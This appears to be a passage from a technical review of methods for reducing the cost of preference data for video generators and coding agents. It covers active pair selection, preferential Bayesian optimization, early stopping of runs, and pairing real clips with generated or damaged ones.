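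APL did seem to prevent collapses, in which a policy's win rate with the judge rises while its general abilities decline sharply, but there were too few runs to establish this. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness with a judge called Beaver, lost 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random choice and nothing with APL. With a weaker judge, it lost 12.4 points with random choice and 0.4 with APL. However, the 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, which is about what one would get if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost little or nothing. On the instruction-following task, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both methods under one judge, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with APL under another, where random choice did no damage.

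### Whether the results conflict

The two papers conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest, because they tested different rules. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, the large-margin rule. Their negative result fits earlier findings by Yang and colleagues, who found that rule worse than random choice, and by Lin and colleagues, who found it unreliable. It provides little evidence about small margins and none about the trace criterion, which has not yet been compared with random choice in a similar online test.

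The studies also differed in timing. Han and colleagues chose all their comparisons in one batch from the reference model, whereas Oh and colleagues drew new candidates from the policy throughout training, so even their random baseline followed the policy as it changed. A coverage rule can help more with a single batch, because no later batch can fill the gaps. It can also help more when there are few labels, because over thousands of comparisons random choice eventually covers most directions. The film-review test used 175 labels, while Oh and colleagues worked with datasets of 10,000 prompts.

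A developer's small one-off batch of agent runs is therefore closer to Han and colleagues' film-review test, but still very different from it. That test used replies of at most 256 tokens and represented each one by the model's internal state at its last token. Nobody has shown that such a summary captures what distinguishes two trajectories of 100,000 tokens, where the important difference may be one command in the middle. Margins are sums over all the tokens the agent wrote, so a margin rule may select partly by length when the pool mixes long and short runs. Yang and colleagues found that dividing by length was slightly harmful, but their replies all had 512 tokens or fewer.

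All of these experiments are also limited by how their pairs were labelled. Muldrew et al., Yang et al., Lin et al. and Oh et al. all used an AI model to label the selected pairs, and a model does not get tired or take longer on a near-tie than on an obvious case. The Anthropic-HH test used human labels, but people had made them long before the pairs were selected. So none of the policy-training experiments measured what happens when a rule selects the hardest comparisons in the pool and an expert has to label them.

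### What the pool costs

Oh and colleagues' main practical objection to active selection is time. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on an H200 processor with APL and 9 seconds with random choice, a factor of 20.2. That is a good reason to choose pairs at random when the outputs are chat replies labeled by an AI. But the additional 172 seconds would cost about 20 cents at an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, which is negligible compared with the cost of an hour or two of a specialist's time.

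However, that measurement includes generating the candidate replies, and this part is no longer small when outputs are expensive. All the experiments drew on large pools of candidates. The table gives the number of outputs generated for each labelled pair, and how much more a selected comparison would cost than an unselected one if each review costs $150, as in the invented agent example.

| Experiment | Outputs per label | Relative cost at $10 per output | Relative cost at $0.55 per output |
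|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, choosing among replies | 8 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Han and colleagues, choosing among prompts | 11 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Yang and colleagues, three rounds | 16 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| Muldrew and colleagues, summaries, margin only | 32 | 2.76 | 1.11 |
| Lin and colleagues | 60 | 4.41 | 1.21 |
| Muldrew and colleagues, film reviews, margin only | 63 | 4.56 | 1.22 |

A selected pair has to be more useful than a random one by at least the factor in the table. In Muldrew and colleagues' film-review test, 512 selected labels improved the policy about as much as 768 random ones, so each was worth roughly one and a half random labels. If the same gain carried over to agents, selection with that pool would save money at $0.55 per run and clearly lose money at $10. Estimating entropy raises the cost further. For summaries, Muldrew and colleagues ranked 8,192 prompts with eight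 sampled replies each, which adds 512 outputs per label.

Active selection is therefore most useful when outputs are cheap to produce but expensive to review, as with ordinary coding tasks that need a specialist's review. It is also useful when the outputs already exist, for instance because the developer ran the agent on a few thousand tasks to evaluate it. The pool then costs nothing extra, and the developer can use the trace criterion to choose pairs from it before anyone has labelled any. A developer who would have to pay $10 or $100 for every candidate has more to gain from choosing the tasks before generating any outputs.

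## Deciding what to generate and when to stop

Developers use acquisition rules to choose among existing outputs, which they have already paid to generate. To spend less on generation, they can decide what is worth producing before producing anything, or start several outputs and abandon the weak ones partway.

### Finding a good setting through duels

Bayesian optimization is a standard way to tune something when every trial is expensive. The developer fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Normally each trial has to return a measured score. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to cases where the only feedback is which of two options a person prefers, and calls each comparison a duel.

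Suppose a studio wants the best settings for a video generator, such as how closely it follows the prompt and how much motion it adds. The method applies the Bradley–Terry model to settings instead of outputs, so each combination of settings has a hidden quality. A Gaussian process, which is a model that expects similar settings to give similar results, then estimates the outcome of every possible duel, including those nobody has held. From these estimates the studio can compute a score for each combination *x*:

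C(x) = average, over all possible opponents x′, of P(x beats x′)

The combination with the highest score is the current best guess. According to González and colleagues, the method needs far fewer comparisons than competing methods to find the best setting, mainly because each duel also gives information about neighbouring settings.

The exploration rule of González and colleagues chooses the next duel using the variance of the *estimate* of p. They reject choosing the duel with the least certain result, where p(1−p) is largest, because p(1−p) stays at 0.25 for two equally good settings however often people compare them. After 100 such duels, the studio would know p to within about 0.05 and the variance of the estimate would have fallen to 0.0025, but the rejected rule would still select the same pair. Another of their rules draws one random preference function from those that fit the data,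 and enters the setting that this function ranks highest in the next duel. Early on the draws vary widely, so the rule explores. Later the draws become similar, and the duels concentrate around the best setting.

More recent work has changed the underlying model. *DT-PBO* (2025), for example, uses a decision tree that people can read. The goal is still to find one preferred option, whereas a developer doing preference learning wants to improve a policy across many tasks. Duels could still help the developer choose the agent's step limit or prompt template before the main collection starts. In the invented agent example, 25 duels would cost $4,250, about a fifth of the budget, but each duel between two runs on the same task would also yield a preference pair.

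*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) deals with experiments that have several outcomes. The developer may not know which trade-offs between those outcomes people prefer, and can ask them without running an experiment. For example, a customer can say whether an agent that solves 60% of tasks at $10 each is better than one that solves 50% at $2, even if neither agent exists.

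### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask people about whole trajectories that a computer has made up. They call the method ReQueST, for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It works as follows:

1. An agent acts at random in the environment with nobody watching. A model trained on the recordings learns which starting states are typical and what each action leads to.
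2. The developer uses this model to construct imaginary trajectories that should be informative.
3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of reward models trains on the labels.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward models. An agent then plans its actions to maximise the learned reward.

Each imaginary trajectory τ maximises

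J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. One looks for behaviour on which the reward models disagree. Another looks for the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the models wrongly approve of. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which adds dangerous states to the data, and the last looks for trajectories unlike any that the person has labelled.

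They use the trolley problem to illustrate why this helps. Two drivers with different moral codes behave identically when one track is empty. The difference shows only in the rare situation where there are people on both tracks, and a developer may wait a long time for real rollouts to produce one.

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods learned about none of these states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the experiments used programs in place of human users, and a program can label a bizarre trajectory as easily as an ordinary one. Reddy and colleagues warn that with λ = 0 the trajectories can become so strange that a person can't understand them.

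### What a simulated query saves and how its errors spread

If simulation costs almost nothing, a comparison costs about *r* instead of 2*g* + *r*. The hypothetical $20,000 budget would then pay for 133 comparisons of agent runs instead of 117, and 400 comparisons of generation-heavy outputs instead of 80.

Those extra comparisons help only if the simulator is accurate enough. If its errors reverse the label on a fraction *e* of evenly matched pairs, the information in each label is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². Simulation then loses its advantage over real outputs once *e* exceeds about 3% for agent runs, or 28% for generation-heavy outputs. These thresholds are optimistic because the calculation treats errors as random. If a simulator consistently underestimates how often builds fail, further labels will reinforce the mistake.

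Whether a simulator error makes a label wrong depends on what the person is labelling. In ReQueST, the person labels the simulated step itself. If the simulation shows a car leaving the road, "unsafe" is the right label for leaving the road, even if the real car would have made the bend. The error may still waste a question. Simulator errors do more harm when training uses the label to judge a decision. If a reviewer prefers plan A because the simulator shows it ending well, but it would really have failed, the policy learns to prefer a failing plan.

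Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, measured this second kind of error. A person supervises a simulated car and sees its predicted path for the next second, or ten steps. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. The method records a preference for the person's action over the car's, both in the current state and in the next *L* predicted states. Nobody asked the person about those later states, where the right correction might be different. A larger *L* covers more of the dangerous situations but makes the labels less accurate. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy's shortfall is at most of order

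√(ε + δ_label) + δ_states

where δ_label measures the errors in the labels, δ_states measures how far the states in the data differ from those the policy visits, and ε is the error left over from training. In the driving task, the success rate was highest at L = 4.

With real people supervising, the car reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best comparison method reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps. In tests where a trained model replaced the person, using a crude predictor that treated all other traffic as stationary lowered the success rate only from 81% to 78%. However, predicting a car's path one second ahead is a favourable case. For a coding agent, a second model could simulate the terminal, but the agent would still have to write every command. This would save the cost of the sandbox and builds but leave most of the token cost.

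### Making real runs differ in useful ways

Unlike a simulator, which can start from any situation, a real agent has to reach a situation through its own actions. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) therefore choose which policies to run. They estimate a reward from the labels so far and add random variation, with more in directions the labels have barely covered. They then train a policy to maximise this altered reward and run it alongside a reference policy. The two runs should differ in ways whose value is still uncertain.

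The developer collects such pairs without requesting labels until the pool contains enough new information, then uses a coverage rule to select the most informative ones. Reviewers can label the whole batch in parallel. In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with selection performed best and used far fewer labels than the versions without it. The labels came from the task's built-in reward.

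This method reduces the number of reviews but not the number of rollouts, since every trajectory in the pool is complete. It also trains a new policy in each round, which takes little compute for a pole on a cart but too much for a large language model. Varying the agent's instructions, such as telling one copy to be cautious and another to be quick, would be a rough substitute that needs less compute, but none of these studies tested it.

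### Stopping coding agents early

Once runs have started, the developer can still save most of their cost by predicting which ones will fail. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, do this for coding agents with a method called Contextual Early Reward (CER). It searches for a good solution in rounds of 20 turns, a turn being one action by the agent and the result it gets back:

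1. The agent starts the task eight times and stops after 20 turns.
2. A judge model retrieves lessons from similar past tasks, compares the eight partial runs, and writes a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for this task at this stage.
3. The judge scores every partial run on each criterion and cites evidence from the run. If runs tie, it writes further criteria to separate them.
4. CER drops any run that scores lower than the point it continued from. It keeps several of the best and samples eight new continuations from them.
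5. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent finishes the run with the highest score.

The score of a partial run is a weighted average, Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ, where rₖ is the run's mark on criterion *k* and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Typical criteria are whether the agent found the relevant code and whether it checked after an edit that nothing else had broken. The scores only have to put the eight runs in the right order, so they don't need to be accurate probabilities of success.

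The lessons come from past runs with known test results. When the judge misordered most of the pairs in a group, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a lesson about the mistake, and Yao and colleagues kept it only if it improved the judge's accuracy. They excluded lessons from the task being judged, but 51–60% of the retrieved lessons came from the same code repository. The lessons may therefore be less helpful to a developer with an unfamiliar code base and no past runs.

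The team tested CER on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two agents. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the tokens used per task, including tokens used for judging.

| Method of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens (millions) | Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 3.15 | 64.5% | 0.64 |
| Best baseline, judging eight finished runs | 63.4% | 25.95 | 69.4% | 5.38 |
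| CER after 20 turns | 64.8% | 3.96 | 68.6% | 1.89 |
| CER after 60 turns | 67.6% | 9.14 | 71.4% | 5.01 |
| Perfect choice among eight finished runs | 76.2% | 25.19 | 78.6% | 5.11 |

At its best, CER closed 51% of the gap between random and perfect choice on Nemotron, compared with 27% for the best baseline. After 20 turns, it beat that baseline with 15% of the tokens. The token saving was much smaller on Qwen, whose runs are shorter. After 40 turns, none of the eight runs had finished on 98 of the 500 tasks with Qwen and on 313 with Nemotron.

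CER's advantage at 60 turns comes from both early prediction and branching. The baselines choose among eight independent, complete runs, while CER keeps branching from its best partial runs and so creates better candidates. The 20-turn results test early prediction more directly, because CER has not branched yet. On Nemotron, CER beat random choice by 6.2 points at that stage, while a trained critic from OpenHands that scored the first 20 turns did slightly worse than random choice.

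Some "partial" runs had also finished by the time CER scored them, so Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks where every run was still going. When CER scored runs after 20 turns, it solved 62.9% of these tasks with Nemotron and the best baseline solved 61.1%, a difference of about eight tasks out of 453. With Qwen, CER solved 63.7% and the baseline solved 64.8%. So judging the first 20 turns was about as good as judging finished runs, which is still impressive given how much less work it takes.

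Yao and colleagues think early prediction works because agents rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a bug. An agent that has opened an unhelpful file will open a better one, but usually to pursue the same explanation. By turn 20, a judge can often tell whether that explanation is plausible.

### Training on unfinished runs

The same team used early scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B on runs that stopped after 40 turns, and ran no tests during training. GPT-5.6 Sol had written a rubric for each task by comparing old runs with known results, and a cheaper model scored the runs. The trained agent solved 51.6% of the test tasks. An agent trained on complete runs and their test results solved 49.7%, and the untrained model solved 44.5%.

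CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting the one-time work of producing the old runs and writing the rubrics. The error bars on its 1.9-point lead also understate the uncertainty, because they cover variation between test runs but not between training runs.

The early scores often disagreed with the tests. Over 21,938 pairs of runs with different test results, the rubric ranked the better run higher 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues summarise the agreement as roughly 60–65%.

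Surprisingly, such a weak signal trained an agent at least as well as the tests did, partly because tests often don't distinguish between runs. In 34.3% of the groups, all eight complete runs received the same reward from the tests, which left nothing to learn from. CER discarded only 9.9% of groups for this reason. If one run finds the faulty module but doesn't fix it and another browses unrelated files, both fail the tests, but they can score differently on a rubric.

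Agreement of 60.9% may be enough for deciding which runs to finish, because a person still makes the final comparison. It would be poor for labeling, since about four in ten labels would be wrong.

### Scoring video before it is finished

A diffusion generator removes noise over perhaps 50 steps from a latent, a compressed representation of the whole clip. A half-finished clip therefore already has its full length but is still noisy. Most video reward models take pixel frames as input and were trained on finished clips, so their scores for noisy clips are unreliable.

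Wu, Po and colleagues (2026), in *Through the PRISM*, use the video generator as the judge, since it had to learn to interpret noisy clips to clean them up. Their model, PRISM, passes the noisy latent through the first 12 blocks of a frozen generator, and a small added network with 21.8 million parameters turns the result into a score. They trained PRISM on 26,391 video pairs with human labels, adding the same amount of noise to both clips in a pair. Three professional annotators compared the clips on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. The team kept a pair only if these judgements did not conflict, so PRISM never trained on trade-offs such as better motion but a worse match.

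The next table shows how often each model picked the clip that people preferred on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties. VideoReward and UnifiedReward are pixel-based models, and the two versions of PRISM use generators with 1.3 and 14 billion parameters.

| Noise level | VideoReward | UnifiedReward | PRISM, 1.3B | PRISM, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 989 (almost pure noise) | 50.6% | 49.9% | 59.6% | 60.4% |
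| 899 | 51.8% | 50.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| 499 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| 299 | 59.9% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| 99 | 67.8% | 75.8% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| 0 (finished) | 72.4% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 74.1% |

The pixel-based models perform at about chance until more than half of the noise is gone, whereas PRISM is nearly at its best by level 499. UnifiedReward is better than PRISM on finished clips. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the pixel-based models because they had to score frames decoded directly from noisy latents. A developer could have the generator estimate the clean clip before scoring, which would take more computation, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

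In the next experiment, PRISM chose which of five candidates per prompt to finish. The advertised saving of up to 10 times comes from choosing after the first of 50 steps with CogVideoX-2B. At that step, PRISM's choice scored 80.52 on VBench, an automatic quality benchmark, and a random choice scored 80.55. Choosing after step 10 raised PRISM's score to 81.16, just above the 81.09 of the best pixel-based model. Random choice alone scored about 0.3 points above the generator's normal score, so a lead of 0.07 means little. The more useful result is that PRISM matched the best pixel-based model on each generator with a third to a quarter of the compute.

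*LatSearch* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores latents after steps 10, 15 and 20 of 50. Each time, it chooses the surviving candidates by a random draw that favours high scores, so one mistaken score doesn't automatically eliminate a good clip. After step 20, only the candidate with the best overall record continues. With six candidates, this took 182 seconds per clip, compared with 77 for an ordinary single clip, and raised the average on VBench-2.0 from 51.9 to 53.8. The gain was smaller for longer and sharper clips, which take the most compute to generate. It fell to 1.4 points for five-second clips and to 0.8 at 720p.

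Early selection also works for still images. In *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models*, Ramos, Cohen and colleagues (2025) halved the computation needed to choose the image that best matched its prompt, while keeping 98% of the performance of a standard scorer applied to finished images.

### The agent budget with early stopping

In the invented agent example, finishing eight runs costs $80. Running all eight to a quarter of their full cost takes $20, and finishing two of them takes another $15. Spending $35 instead of $80 leaves enough money for 108 comparisons instead of 86. The table extends the calculation to generation-heavy outputs and leaves out the cost of judging.

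| Plan for each comparison | Agent runs | Generation-heavy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Generate two | 117 | 80 |
| Start eight, finish two, stop the rest at a tenth of their cost | 113 | 64 |
| Start eight, finish two, stop the rest at a quarter of their cost | 108 | 50 |
| Finish all eight | 86 | 23 |

No plan yields more comparisons for the same budget than generating just two outputs, so a chosen pair has to be more useful than an unselected one to be worth the expense. With early stopping at a quarter of the cost, it has to be 1.09 times as useful for agent runs and 1.6 times as useful for generation-heavy outputs. Without early stopping, the thresholds are 1.35 and 3.4.

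At the token price assumed earlier, judging eight partial agent runs might add about a dollar per comparison, which would reduce the number of comparisons the budget buys from 108 to 107. But the first quarter of a run's turns may cost much less than a quarter of the run, because the agent rereads a history that keeps growing. In the Nemotron experiment, seven extra 20-turn starts and all the judging added about 26% to the tokens of a single run. At that rate, the extra starts in the example would cost $2 or $3 per comparison instead of $15, and the budget would buy about 115 comparisons. Providers often charge less for text that a model rereads, so the saving in dollars would be smaller than the saving in tokens.

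The claim that the selected pairs would be more useful is an inference. Yao et al., Wu et al. and Zhao et al. all showed that early scores can help choose one good output to deliver, and Yao et al. also showed that the scores can serve as a training reward. None of them combined stopping outputs early, having people compare the remaining ones, and training a policy on those comparisons.

Choosing runs for a preference pair also differs from choosing a single best output. Finishing the two highest-scoring runs gives the reviewer two good candidates that may be hard to tell apart. The highest- and lowest-scoring runs are easier to compare, but if the early score is reliable, the reviewer's answer adds little information. If the score is as weak as CER's rubric was in training, the answer would still be hard to predict. Runs that branch from the same partial run share their first 20 or 40 turns,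 so the reviewer has less to read, but the label gives no information about the decisions the agent made before the split.

### Slow starters and late failures

An unfinished run has a chance of success but no result yet. Suppose eight partial runs each have a 60% chance of succeeding, and whatever determines their outcomes happens later. Even a perfect early judge would have to score them equally, so the developer would pay for six extra starts and learn nothing from them. In a coding run, for example, a score at turn 20 can't reflect whether the last edit will break an unrelated feature or whether the agent will delete the wrong directory while cleaning up.

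In video, "late" refers to the denoising steps, not the end of the clip. A diffusion model works on all the frames at once and tends to settle the layout before the fine detail. An early score can therefore reveal a missing person more easily than a flickering texture or a badly formed hand, even if the person should have appeared only in the final second.

Early scores reveal little about failures that happen late, and they are misleading for agents that start slowly. One agent may spend its first 20 turns reading code and reproducing the bug, while another edits a plausible file straight away. CER writes its criteria for the current stage of the task, which should partly protect the careful agent from low early scores. Still, 48% of its criteria concerned implementation and editing, and only 23% concerned exploration and diagnosis. CER also drops any continuation that scores below its starting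 point, which could eliminate an agent that has just undone a bad edit to start over.

If the early judge regularly stops careful runs, reviewers won't see those runs and can't say they prefer them. The random draw in LatSearch offers some protection against this. With six candidates, one with a 5% share of the weight still has a 26% chance of surviving a scoring round. A developer could use a similar draw to choose which agent runs to finish, but would sometimes pay to finish a run that was as bad as it looked.

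## Making pairs from real or altered examples

Even with early stopping, the developer still has to finish two outputs and have a person compare them. Another approach is to take at least one example in each pair from existing material, such as a real video or a successful agent run, and decide in advance which example to label as better. If the developer assumes that a real video is better than a generated one, nobody has to compare the two.

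These methods are meant to save generation time and labelling effort. Cheng, Dong and colleagues cite the 550 seconds per CogVideoX clip mentioned earlier, a figure from early 2025. Du and colleagues cite the low yield of human labelling, which gave them only 1,068 good pairs, the 10.9% mentioned earlier.

An ordinary comparison costs 2*g* + *r*. Pairing a real video with a generated one costs *g*, plus the cost of finding and preparing the real video. Pairing a real video with a damaged copy of itself requires no generation. In the invented agent example, $20,000 would buy 2,000 pairs instead of 117 if the winning runs already existed. If a specialist first had to carry out each task by hand for $150, the same budget would buy only 125 pairs.

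### A real video against a generated one

Du and colleagues built their pairs for image-to-video generation, in which the model continues a given first frame:

1. They collected about 5,000 real clips of people and discarded those that barely moved, cut often between shots, or contained heavy effects or a lot of text.
2. They converted the rest to the generator's format of 81 frames at 16 frames per second, with matching resolution and shape.
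3. They took the first frame of each clip, and a multimodal model wrote a prompt describing the clip.
4. Five video generators each produced a clip from the same frame and prompt.
5. The team labelled the real clip as preferred and each generated clip as rejected.

This gave 4,932 pairs from 996 real clips. The human-labelled pairs came from the same generated clips, and their number is consistent with comparing every possible pair for each prompt. Using real videos therefore saved ten days of annotation but did not reduce the number of clips the team had to generate. It did use those clips more efficiently, with one pair per generated clip instead of one good pair for every 4.6 under human labelling.

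The team then trained Wan2.1-I2V-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using ordinary DPO. People judged the trained model's clips better in visual quality than the original model's in 278 cases and worse in 141, with 75 ties. When they compared its clips with those from the same model trained on 4,932 human-labelled pairs, they judged its clips better in 217 cases and worse in 95, with 183 ties.

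That second result shows only that real-video pairs beat mediocre human-labelled pairs. To reach 4,932 human-labelled pairs, Du and colleagues filled about a third of the set with pairs whose average scores differed by only about one point on a five-point scale. Even among the pairs with a wider gap, two thirds had a winner that scored below 4. Training on this set lowered the model's overall ranking on VBench. A comparison with just the 1,068 pairs that had both a wider gap and a winner scoring at least 4 would have been more informative.

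*RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses real clips as the preferred examples of human movement, because generated clips often have tangled limbs. If every generated candidate has this fault, a reviewer can only choose the least bad one, whereas a real clip shows correct movement. To build the dataset, RealAction-5K, the team collected clips of everyday actions such as eating and walking, removed poor ones with a video-understanding model, and had people inspect the rest. For each clip, CogVideoX-5B, the model being trained, generated three rejected versions from the same caption and different random noise. If the dataset's name reflects the number of clips, that makes about 15,000 pairs.

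Ten people then judged five models on 18 test cases. RealDPO scored 73.3 for overall quality, compared with 65.6 for the original model and 58.2 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the real clips alone. LiFT and VideoAlign, which rely on learned reward models, scored 67.3 and 61.0. These figures are consistent with 180 marks per model on the five-point scale described in the paper's appendix, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. The paper calls them win rates, but win rates among five ranked models would have to average 50, and these average 65. If they are percentages of the maximum mark, RealDPO's average mark was modestly higher than the original model's, at 3.67 compared with 3.28, on a very small test.

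The automatic scores were mixed. A video-understanding model rated RealDPO's motion slightly above the original's on the team's own 18 cases (91.7% against 90.2%) and slightly below it on a wider benchmark (89.5% against 89.9%).

### What else distinguishes real footage

A real clip differs from a generated one in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference matters. Suppose every real clip has both more natural motion and more camera grain than its generated counterpart, so the difference in features is always g = (1, 1). A policy that has learned weights (2, 0), for motion alone, gives each pair a margin of 2, as does one that has learned (0, 2), for grain alone. The DPO loss is the same for both, however many such pairs are added. To distinguish them, the developer would need some pairs in which the clip with more natural motion has less grain.

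Du and colleagues remove several of these shortcuts by giving both clips the same format and starting them from the same frame, so the policy can't learn to prefer a resolution or a subject. The clips may still differ in grain, compression and camera shake.

In Du and colleagues' text-to-video experiment, the policy picked up general traits of the real clips. They paired 12,000 real videos, many with complex scenes and large movements, with clips generated from descriptions of those videos. After DPO, the VBench score for amount of motion rose from 0.34 to 0.50, while the score for keeping the subject consistent fell from 0.967 to 0.958. They attribute the change to the content of the real videos.

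People preferred the trained model's visual quality 297 to 112 when the loss included an additional fine-tuning term, although this version raised the motion score less. The constructed difference seems to have overlapped with what people wanted. But a policy trained this way may also add movement to a scene that should be still, and if the developer had chosen calm footage, training would have pushed the policy toward less movement.

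The source of the rejected clips matters too. Cheng, Yang and colleagues generated all of their rejected clips with the model in training, so each pair contains a mistake that the model makes. In Du and colleagues' set of 4,932 pairs, four fifths of the rejected clips came from other generators. A model trained on those pairs may learn to avoid faults it rarely had, although it could still learn the general advantages of real footage. Neither team varied the source of the rejected clips while keeping the real ones fixed.

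### A real video against a damaged copy

Discriminator-Free DPO, the method of Cheng, Dong and colleagues, removes the generator from data collection. The developer takes a real clip as the preferred output and makes the rejected one by damaging it:

- To damage the motion, the developer reverses the clip or shuffles a block of frames covering up to a fifth of its length.
- To damage the picture, the developer adds blur, a colour shift or random noise.
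- A hybrid copy has both kinds of damage, such as reversed frames with shifted colours.

This avoids the camera-grain problem, at least for reversed clips, because both sides contain exactly the same frames, so the policy can lower the loss only by learning about their order. However, the damage may not resemble the model's own mistakes. A generator may give a walking woman a third leg, but it is unlikely to produce a clip of her that is perfect except for running backwards.

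The researchers trained CogVideoX-2B on pairs from a public dataset of 5 million captioned videos, but did not say how many they used. Thirty people rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Model | Visual quality | Motion | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CogVideoX-2B | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on real clips | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Discriminator-Free DPO | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

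The large gain in motion suggests that a model can learn something useful about real faults from artificial damage. In the paper's example of a woman walking through a market, training with damaged pictures made the clip clearer but left errors in her legs. Training with damaged motion made her walk more smoothly but blurred the image, and only training with the hybrid copies improved both. Each kind of damage seems to have corrected mainly its own kind of fault, so a developer would have to anticipate the faults that matter. Cheng, Dong and colleagues concede that their distortions "imperfectly mimic generative artifacts".

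Comparing the method with supervised fine-tuning helps estimate what the damaged copies contributed, because the method's loss adds a fine-tuning term on the real clips to the DPO term. The estimate is the gap between the last two rows, and it assumes that both models trained on the same clips for equally long, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. The comparison can't show that damaged copies are as good as pairs of generated clips with human labels, because no model in the study trained on such pairs. It also doesn't show whether the type of damage matters much, or whether any obviously worse clip would do.

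Pairing real clips with damaged copies may carry a further risk. *DenseDPO* (2025) warns that DPO can make a model unlearn real footage when the two clips in a pair share most of their pixels.

### The theoretical defence

Cheng, Dong and colleagues also claim to prove that their method works even though real and generated videos follow different distributions. They treat a video as a sequence of frames, each chosen after the ones before it, and prove four results:

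1. If one policy's choices are better on average than another's, as measured by the expected future reward, its videos earn at least as much reward.
2. The Bradley–Terry model still holds if one replaces the reward of a whole video with the sum of these frame-by-frame advantages.
3. The best policy under a penalty for moving away from the reference model has an exact form, much like the one behind ordinary DPO.
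4. The sum that nobody can compute again cancels, so the chance of preferring one video to another is σ(u − δ). Here u is the implicit reward margin, and δ is a correction for how far the policy has moved from the reference model along each video.

None of this is evidence for or against the claim. The results concern a "human-preferred generated video" and a less preferred one, and do not cover real clips or damaged copies. The first result starts from a policy that is already better and does not show that training on damaged copies produces one. The setting also differs from the experiment because CogVideoX removes noise from all frames together and the paper's training loss has no δ.

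A better defence is that the derivation of DPO allows pairs that the current policy did not produce. It does require labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and pairs varied enough to determine the rewards of the outputs that matter. Real clips and their damaged copies are not varied enough, because no pair contains a clip that the model generated. Whether the model can apply what it learns from these pairs to generated clips therefore has to be tested, and the motion ratings are better evidence on this than the proofs.

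### A successful agent run against the model's own

For agents, a real example has to be a full trajectory. Companies have plenty of code changes written by people, but a finished change doesn't record which files the programmer opened or which attempts failed, so DPO has no actions to train on. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, use a stronger model in place of a human expert. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, works as follows:

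1. GPT-4o attempts the training tasks. The developer keeps only runs to which the environment gives a high score, which usually means complete success.
2. A smaller model learns to imitate these runs. A frozen copy of it becomes the reference model.
3. The smaller model attempts the same tasks from the start. If its run scores lower than the expert run, the two form a pair.
4. The smaller model also takes over partway through expert runs. Its continuation forms a pair with the expert's continuation from the same point.
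5. Shorter pairs compare a few consecutive actions, such as carrying an apple to the sink and washing it, with an equal number of actions by the smaller model.

The tests covered household tasks in ALFWorld, a text world with 3,553 training tasks, as well as online shopping and database queries. The table gives average scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
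| Imitating the expert runs | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Also imitating the model's own successes | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Pairs of whole runs | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Pairs of continuations | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Hierarchical Preference Learning | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Pairs of whole runs, which most closely resemble the pairs in the real-video methods, added 2.5 to 3.5 points compared with imitation alone. The full method added 6 to 7 points, but it also presents the short pairs in order of difficulty. In a separate test, that ordering accounted for 2.5 points of the 7B model's score.

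GPT-4o averaged only 33.2 on these tests, so the expert runs were good more because the environment had checked them than because of GPT-4o's skill. These checks make the labels on whole runs more trustworthy than those on real videos. If the smaller model does as well as the expert by another route, the pair is dropped. Without such a check, DPO would push the model away from a good solution.

The check covers only what the environment measures. In the shopping task, for instance, the score depends on whether the product's features, options and price match the request. A run that buys the right item after a careless search gets a full score and can become an expert run. Gao and colleagues also warn that the smaller model may inherit GPT-4o's biases.

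Labels on the short pairs are less certain. To estimate how good a few actions are, the method has the reference model finish the task five times from that point and averages the scores. Gao and colleagues use these estimates to filter and sort the pairs, and their lowest threshold is a gap of 0.4. If two sets of actions each led to success half the time, the expert's actions would still come out ahead by 0.4 or more in 17% of cases by chance, with five attempts each.

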